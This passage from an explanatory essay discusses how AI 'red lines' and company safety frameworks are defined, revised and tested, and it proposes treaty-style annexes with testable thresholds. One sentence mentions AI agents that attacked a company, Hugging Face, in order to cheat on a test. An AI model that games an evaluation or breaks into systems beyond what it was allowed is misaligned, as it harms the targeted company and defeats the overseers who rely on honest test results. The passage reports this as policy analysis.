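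A company can also change its own definition. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and may revise its levels, and OpenAI announced a revision two weeks before it rated Astra Critical. Even an honest revision looks suspicious so close to a rating. The Beijing wording has stayed the same since March 2024, but people can still come to interpret it differently, because help that seemed "substantial" in 2024 may seem ordinary to someone who has used newer models for two years. A better protection than fixed wording is to require an outside body to approve changes and to keep the old definition in force for any model already in training.

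The best argument for broad wording is that nobody can foresee every route to disaster, a difficulty that *Dark Speculation* also stresses. The red line covers attacks like the Hugging Face intrusion, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold does not, even though the signers could hardly have predicted that agents would attack a company to cheat on a test.

A broad red line is most useful after something has gone wrong, when people can argue over whether a known event crossed it. Testers examining an unreleased model have to choose particular tasks, and if the definition doesn't specify them, each tester will choose different ones.

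A government can use both approaches. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI red lines partly to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and the chemical treaty combines the two. It has a general ban that depends on purpose, and it also lists particular chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the general ban already covered it, although it was not on the lists. Members added Novichok agents the following year.

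The Beijing red lines could work the same way. The two sentences would stay as they are, and an annex would hold testable versions, which an independent body could update as models and defences changed. A developer whose model passed every test in the annex would still break the rule if it knew the model could do serious harm by another route. Proving what the developer knew would be difficult, so the rule would also need to require developers to report dangerous abilities that the tests had missed.
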